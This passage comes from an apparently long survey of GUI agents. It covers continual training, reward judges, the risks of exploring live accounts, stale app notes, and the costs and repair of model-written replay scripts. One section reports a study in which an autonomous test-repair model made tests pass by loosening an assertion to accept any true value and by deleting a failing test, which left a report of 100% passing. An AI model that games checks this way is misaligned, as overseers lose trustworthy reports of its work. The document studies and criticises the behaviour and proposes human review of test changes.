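It also loosens the clipping limit for correct clicks that the model had considered unlikely. Ordinary training lets the probability of an action count as growing by a factor of at most 1.2 per update. GUI-AC raises the limit to

1 + 0.2(1 + 3(1 − p̂))

If one attempt in four succeeds, the penalty grows by 15% and the limit rises to 1.65, so the model can move faster from the old position to the new one.

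Lin and colleagues used their method, GUI-AC, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on phone screens, then desktop screens, then web pages. The final model got 84.0% of clicks correct on a standard test, against 81.7% for the best earlier method. After the later training, accuracy on the earlier platforms had risen by 1.6 points with GUI-AC and 0.7 points with the earlier method, so neither method caused forgetting on average. The test covers only single clicks, and the platforms share many conventions, so it does not show whether an agent would remember the workflow of a particular app.

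Written notes avoid this kind of forgetting, because adding a page about one app does not change the others. TutorialGUI, for example, never alters a skill that has passed replay. Training a separate adapter for each app also prevents forgetting, but what the agent learns in one app then does not help it in the next.

### Where the reward comes from

A company can write programs that check an agent's results in its own software, as benchmarks do, but each kind of practice task needs its own program. In someone else's app, a model usually has to judge the attempts, and Gu and colleagues' agent gained less than half as much from a model's judgements as from a check of the actual results.

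Xiao and colleagues built a more accurate judge by having one model describe each screen and action in words and a second model check that text against the task. Their judge was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored the screenshots directly.

A judge that is 90% accurate gives less reliable rewards in an unfamiliar app, where most attempts fail. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, and 10 attempts out of 100 succeed. It will accept 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so half the rewards go to failed attempts. If 40 of the 100 succeed, it will accept 36 successes and 6 failures, so only one reward in seven is wrong. The judge's errors therefore do the most harm at the start, when the agent knows least about the app.

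Breaking a task into smaller claims may help, because a model can check more easily that a molecule appears in a list than that an entire analysis is correct. In a separate test of TutorialGUI, Fu and colleagues reran 349 skills with four new sets of values each, and their judge reached the same verdict in 97.7% of cases. The verdicts are therefore consistent, but the judge could be repeating the same mistakes.

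### What practice can damage in a live account

CoAdapt-GUI makes up to 160 attempts in each new app. Practising how to send a message from a live account could send up to eight unwanted messages per round. Xiao and colleagues say exploration could delete data or trigger financial transactions, and Guo and colleagues add that it could expose private information. Both teams trained their agents on emulated phones.

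Resetting the app matters for learning as well as safety, because attempts can be compared fairly only if they start from the same state. If the agent's first attempt at deleting three recipes succeeds, the second has nothing to delete. An emulator can restore the recipes, but in a live account somebody would have to put them back, and nobody can take back a message that a customer has read.

A test account avoids most of the damage. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) used test accounts and controlled devices, and kept the raw screenshots private. But some apps don't offer test accounts. A new account, unlike the real one, may have empty lists and welcome screens, and may lack the permissions or years of data that make a task difficult.

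An agent can also explore more carefully. The instructions in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) require the exploring agent to list controls that are risky or change the app's state, along with safe routes for looking around. Opening menus and reading pages is usually harmless, but an agent in an unfamiliar app may not know that a button is risky until it has pressed it. Reading the documentation first avoids this risk. In TutorialGUI, knowledge cards made from tutorials, without any practice, were enough on their own to raise GPT-5.5's success rate from 19.9% to 32.4%.

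### When notes go out of date

Notes about an app describe the version the agent explored. AppAgent identifies a control by the name in the app's code, or else by its type, size and content, so an update can stop a note from matching its control, just as it can break a script's locator. A note can also match a control whose function has changed. *REBASE* (2026) tested stored experience on new versions of nine apps and found that out-of-date experience fails silently. Comparing the relevant parts of the old and new accessibility trees was enough to repair most of the failing steps.

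Several systems try to limit the harm from outdated notes. *Coati* (2026) keeps a manual for each app, labelled with the app's version and language, and follows the current screen when it conflicts with the manual. *MAGNET* (2026) ranks its memories by how recently and how often the agent has used them. This gradually removes old notes, but just after a redesign the most-used note may be out of date. According to *DeltaReplay* (2026), a stored map of an app needs repair or renewed exploration after a major update.

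General notes stay valid longer than specific ones. "Reopen the item and check its content" still applies after almost any redesign of Markor, but "tap the red button in the bottom-right corner" is wrong once the button moves or changes colour. General notes also help less with navigation, as AnyAppBench's lists of sub-goals showed. An agent probably needs both kinds, with the specific ones labelled by app version so that its owner can discard them after an update.

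An adapter is harder to maintain, because nobody can read it to find the parts that refer to the old design. In TIMEWARP, training on a single website design lowered an agent's success on newer designs, and an adapter trained on one version of an app could have the same effect. Its owner can remove it and return to the original model, or train a new adapter. For CoAdapt-GUI, retraining takes nine or ten hours per app on a high-end graphics processor, and also requires the emulator, the practice tasks and the checks.

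## Scripts that models write, store and repair

Even on a familiar app, an agent calls a model at every step of every run. If a company files the same report each morning, most of those calls repeat the previous day's reasoning. A model can instead work out the task once and save it as a routine, either as program code or as a recording with blanks for the values that change. An ordinary program then runs the routine and calls the model again only when the routine fails.

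These methods are a form of record and replay in which a model does the recording, the replaying or both. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) lists several combinations. For example, a person can demonstrate a task for a model to repeat with new values, or an untrusted model can explore in an isolated environment and a trusted model can do the replay.

### Replaying an agent's own run

In *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026), an agent completes a task and a program confirms the result. The system then drops the wasted actions, about 30% of the total, and marks each remaining action as fixed, such as a click on Save, or flexible, such as typed text. On replay, it finds each click's target by image. If it cannot find one target, a model looks for that target only. If the wrong app is open or the task no longer fits the recorded actions, a model replans the whole task.

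Zhao and colleagues replayed 159 OSWorld tasks that an agent had already completed, using a lower screen resolution so that clicks at the old coordinates would miss. The first runs took a median of about 4.5 minutes and 572,000 tokens, the units of text and image that model providers charge for. With GPT-5.5 as a fallback, the replays completed 145 tasks (91.2%), with a median of 127.5 seconds and 20,370 tokens. When GPT-5.5 instead read old recordings and planned each step itself, it completed 91.8% of the tasks but used 586,386 tokens. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from skipping model calls.

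*Good to Go* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that send commands to other programs. Its method records the commands once, replaces the changing values with variables, and has a fallback for failed replays.

### What 1,000 runs cost

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a hand-written script with an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a cheap model, on the real task of downloading breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script took 16.07 seconds per patient and cost $0.030 per report, including cloud servers. The agent took 207.21 seconds and cost $0.187.

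There was about one report per patient, so these figures roughly describe one run of a ten-step task. Per step, the agent took about 21 seconds and cost about 1.9 cents, and the script took about 1.6 seconds and cost about 0.3 cents.

In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three models turn recordings of agent runs into programs for seven tasks, such as adding a contact. When this worked, the program had to be used between 4.4 and 18.7 times to recover the cost of three recorded runs plus the writing. In the most expensive case, writing the program cost $3.55, about as much as 19 agent runs.

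Let *W* be this writing cost, *s* the cost of a script run, *a* the cost of an agent run, and *f* the share of runs in which the script fails. If the agent redoes each failed run from the start, *N* runs cost

W + N(s + f·a)

If a model also rewrites the script after every failure, the total rises by N·f·W. The results for 1,000 runs are illustrative, because they combine prices from two studies:

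| Share of runs in which the script fails | Cost if the agent redoes the run | Time | Cost if a model also rewrites the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $34 | 4.5 hours | $34 |
| 1% | $35 | 5.0 hours | $71 |
| 5% | $43 | 7.3 hours | $221 |
| 20% | $71 | 16.0 hours | $782 |
| No script, agent does every run | $187 | 57.6 hours | – |

If an agent takes over whenever the script fails, the script costs less than full agent control until it fails in about 82% of runs. If a model rewrites the script after every failure, that threshold drops to about 4%. Rewriting after a slow page load is wasteful because the old script would have worked on the next run. After a redesign, however, every later run fails until the script is repaired. If the redesign comes after run 500, the total cost is $127 without a repair and $37 with a single rewrite. A program should therefore rerun a failed script before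 calling a model to repair it.

The table leaves out unsuccessful attempts to write the script. Only 11 of the 20 attempts that Ming and colleagues recorded produced a working program, and with one of the models a failed attempt cost 6.6 times as much as a successful one at the median. If *p* is the chance of success, *C* the cost of a successful attempt and *F* the cost of a failed one, the expected bill is

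C + (1/p − 1)·F

With *p* = 0.55 and *F* = 6.6*C*, that is about 6.4*C*, which would add about $16 for the 1,000 runs above. For a task that runs 30 times, which an agent could do for less than $6, the added cost would be enough to rule out writing a script. The average hides large differences between tasks, though. All three models succeeded in deleting a note, but none succeeded in saving a map marker.

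The table also assumes that every failure is visible. If a wrong record costs $5 to find and correct, 31 extra wrong records would cancel the script's advantage of about $153.

### The locator problem returns

Like a recorded script, a stored routine finds its targets by text, identifier or picture, so the same changes break it. Ming and colleagues had a model write a program that adds events to the calendar in OpenApps. The program worked on the original page but failed when the researchers renamed the submit button or put a dialog in the way.

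An agent then took over after such a failure, from whatever was on the screen. The combination succeeded in seven of eight runs with one of these changes. By the time the program reached the renamed button or the dialog, it had usually filled in all six fields of the form, so the agent had little left to do. These seven runs cost about 0.1 cents each, while an agent that started from the beginning cost about 0.85 cents for each run it completed.

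Across all twelve runs, including four on the unchanged page, the program with a backup agent succeeded 11 times and the agent alone 7 times. Interrupted model calls caused four of the agent's five failures, and both methods succeeded in all five pairs of runs where both reached the altered control, so the difference is not evidence that the program handles change better.

The agent takes over only if the program detects the failure, and Ming and colleagues did not test silent failures. EchoPath checks the starting screen before it begins a replay. Zhao and colleagues tested this check on 50 unsuitable screens, mostly from a different app, and it accepted 11. They say the system is best suited to workplaces that control their app versions, themes and screen settings.

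A stricter check would stop more bad replays but also more good ones, and each rejected step goes back to the model at full price. *Activity Frames* (2026) estimates this cost for 20 recurring routines, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Replay saves about 99% of a step's cost when the check passes, but the check passes for only 41.5% of steps. The total therefore falls only from $125.81 to $74.46. Giving the agent a written plan and letting it choose every action costs $20.96. These figures are calculated from token counts and assume that the agent follows the plan well. Still, where checks often fail, it may be better to store a plan for the agent to read than a routine to replay.

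### SKILL.nb: code for some steps, instructions for others

In SKILL.nb, El Hattami and colleagues store each workflow as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Each step has a purpose, a plain-language procedure, and checks to run before and after it, and some steps also have code.

In one of their examples, the agent asks GitLab to merge one branch of a project into another. The first step is to reach the page for a new merge request. Beforehand, the program checks that the user is logged in and that the project's path is valid. Afterwards, it checks that the web address contains "/-/merge_requests/new" and that the page shows the controls for choosing the two branches.

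The system writes code for a step once enough successful runs support it. If the step later needs too many repairs, the system drops the code and the model follows the plain-language procedure again, so steps that keep changing tend to stay with the model. The system retires a whole workflow when repairs accumulate across it. In a simple version with fixed limits, a step gains code after three supporting runs and loses it after five repairs. The full system sets separate limits for groups of similar sites and steps. It replays past decisions and picks the cheapest limit that keeps a cautious estimate of the share of harmful changes within 5%.

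A step runs as follows:

1. The program makes the check before the step. If it fails, an agent tries to correct the situation.
2. The program runs the step's code, if there is any, and then makes the check after the step.
3. If that check fails, the model follows the written procedure.
4. If the check still fails, the model works from the purpose alone.
5. If a quarter of the workflow's steps have failed or needed repair, the agent plans the rest of the task again.

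Repairs do not enter the stored workflow during the run. Other agents review them afterwards, against logs and tasks that used to work. They cannot simply rerun a step such as creating a merge request, because that would create a second request.

El Hattami and colleagues tested SKILL.nb on the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of working copies of websites. It completed 53.7% of them starting with nothing stored, compared with 49.8% for the next best method, ReasoningBank, which stores lessons as text. It then repeated each solved task three times, with reworded instructions and different starting pages, and succeeded all three times on 91.7% of them (76.2% for ReasoningBank). It fixed 72.9% of the failed workflows within two repair attempts. After these repairs, 4.2% of previously working tasks failed, compared with 15% to 17% for the other methods.

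They also removed parts of the system and ran each version on 258 hard tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Working tasks that failed after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Plain language only, no code | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| Code only, no fallback | 31.0% | 14.7% |
| No checks | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| No removal of code or workflows | 34.1% | 12.4% |

Each version ran once, and the success rates are close enough that chance could explain some of the differences. The versions differ more clearly in the last column, where updates without checks broke more than five times as many working tasks as updates with them.

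### Workflows from GitLab 15.7 on later versions

The GitLab upgrade described earlier, in which a link labelled "48 Commits" became a History button, was part of a larger experiment. El Hattami and colleagues let three methods learn from 180 tasks on version 15.7 and froze what each had stored. They then repeated the tasks on versions 16.11 and 18.9, and also ran each method there with nothing stored:

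| Method | 16.11, nothing stored | 16.11, stored on 15.7 | 18.9, nothing stored | 18.9, stored on 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |

Old experience made the other two methods 10 to 15 points worse. Both give the model stored text to read, and the researchers found that this text often contained details of the old pages, such as the identifiers of elements to click. A stored routine can therefore mislead even an agent that is free to ignore it.

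SKILL.nb completed about 60% of the tasks with or without the workflows from 15.7, so keeping them had almost no effect on success. Any benefit would have to be lower cost, but El Hattami and colleagues do not report the cost of these runs or how often the old code still worked. If most steps fell back to the model, the stored code saved little. The experiment also did not test a plain script, so it does not show how much better SKILL.nb survives an upgrade than ordinary code.

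The checks can go out of date too. In the merge-request example, the check after the opening step also looks for the words "New merge request" on the page. If GitLab reworded that heading, the check would reject a correct page and call the model unnecessarily. Passing a wrong page is a more serious error, because the workflow then continues.

### Repairs that pass and are wrong

A model repairing an invoicing script can use any route that gets the invoice entered. A test is meant to show whether the app works, so repairing it the same way can hide a bug. Suppose a developer accidentally removes the Save button from a toolbar and the test fails. If a model changes the script to use a Save command in a menu, the test passes and nobody learns about the missing button.

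Santos de Moura and colleagues distinguish structural changes, such as a renamed identifier, which call for a new locator, from logical changes to what the app does, which usually call for a new test. Both can look the same to a repair tool, which detects only that an element is missing. The 449 broken locators in their dataset would be useful for measuring how well models repair locators. But a new locator is the right answer for all of them, so the dataset can't measure how often a model repairs a test that should have failed.

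*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) shows how a model may behave when its only goal is to make tests pass. The system chose what to test in a large business application, wrote the tests, ran them and repaired the ones that failed. Lee analysed 300 of its reports, covering ten groups of related tests. In seven groups, all remaining tests eventually passed, after an average of 3.4 rounds of repair.

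Two of these seven successes were not real repairs. In one group, a test required a value to equal 5, and in the fourth round the model changed it to accept any value that the programming language treats as true, so 3 or 400 would also pass. In the other group, the model deleted a test it had failed to fix, and the report then showed 100% of tests passing. Without these two groups, the success rate is 50%.

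Ten groups from one application are too few to give a reliable rate, and Lee alone classified the outcomes. Most of the repairs were also to tests that the system had just written and that had never worked. Tests that a redesign breaks may be easier to repair, since they worked before, but the model's incentive is the same in both cases.

Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks and any reduction in the number of tests. A program can enforce this by comparing the test before and after the repair. This comparison would have caught both false repairs, but not the repair involving the missing Save button, where the model changed only a step, so a person would have to review changed steps too. The team could also run the repaired test on a copy of the app with a deliberate fault, and discard the repair if the test still passes.

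Office scripts can go wrong when a control changes its meaning. Suppose the "Pay" button on a payment page schedules an invoice for its due date, three weeks away, and a new version replaces it with "Pay now" and "Schedule payment". A model repairing the script may choose "Pay now" because its wording is closest, the same error that matching by similarity score would produce. Every later step still works, but the invoice is paid three weeks early. A stored purpose like those in SKILL.nb would help if it is written as "schedule the payment for the due date" and not "click Pay".

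A change in a field's meaning may not break the script. If the "Amount" field used to exclude tax and now includes it, the script still finds the field and enters the figure without tax, so the model is not called to repair the script. An agent that reads the page on every run may notice the new words beside the field. A script can catch the error only if it has a separate check, such as comparing the total on the confirmation page with the invoice.

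### Where scripts win and where agents win

The laboratory portal did not change during the study by Schulz and colleagues, and the script did better than the agent on every measure where they differed. The script collected all 71 reports in both weeks. The agent missed five in the first week and none in the second, for the same patients, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The script downloaded five documents it should have skipped, and the agent downloaded 11. The team used the logs to trace the script's errors to one cause, reading the wrong part of the page, and saw no more of them after correcting it. A fixed script tends to make the same mistake each time, so people can find and fix the fault.

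A script can be more reliable than the agent it came from. In Ming's study, the programs succeeded on 178 of 180 sets of inputs for Android tasks, and the agents succeeded on 157. One model's calendar program handled all 30 of its inputs, while the agent using that model handled 14.

The agent doesn't depend on the old screen, so it does best when tasks seldom recur or the interface changes often. At the prices used above, a model-written script pays for itself only if the task runs at least about 7 times between changes when the script is cheap to write, or about 24 times when it is expensive. These figures don't count failed attempts.

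Because nobody knows in advance how often a task will recur, Ming and colleagues propose having a model write a program only when the expected saving from future runs exceeds the expected cost of writing it, including failed attempts. A second rule limits total spending to 1.25 times what the agent would have cost for all tasks so far. In simulations based on real sequences of work, such as hospital cases and Wikipedia edits, this approach cost 17.3% less on average than using the agent for everything, though it cost slightly more in 3 of 12 conditions. Having a model write a program as soon as there were enough recordings cost more on average than never writing one.

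A company that runs a task hundreds of times a month in its own software should therefore use a script. Before an upgrade, it can run the script on a copy of the new version, have a model propose repairs, and have a person review them. For a frequent task on somebody else's website, it is better to use a script with an agent as backup and to check the result separately. An agent suits a company that visits forty suppliers' portals a few times a year each, because most of the forty scripts would be out of date before they had saved as much as they cost. For payments and other actions that nobody can undo, a script that stops and asks a person is safer than a model repair or an agent that carries on.
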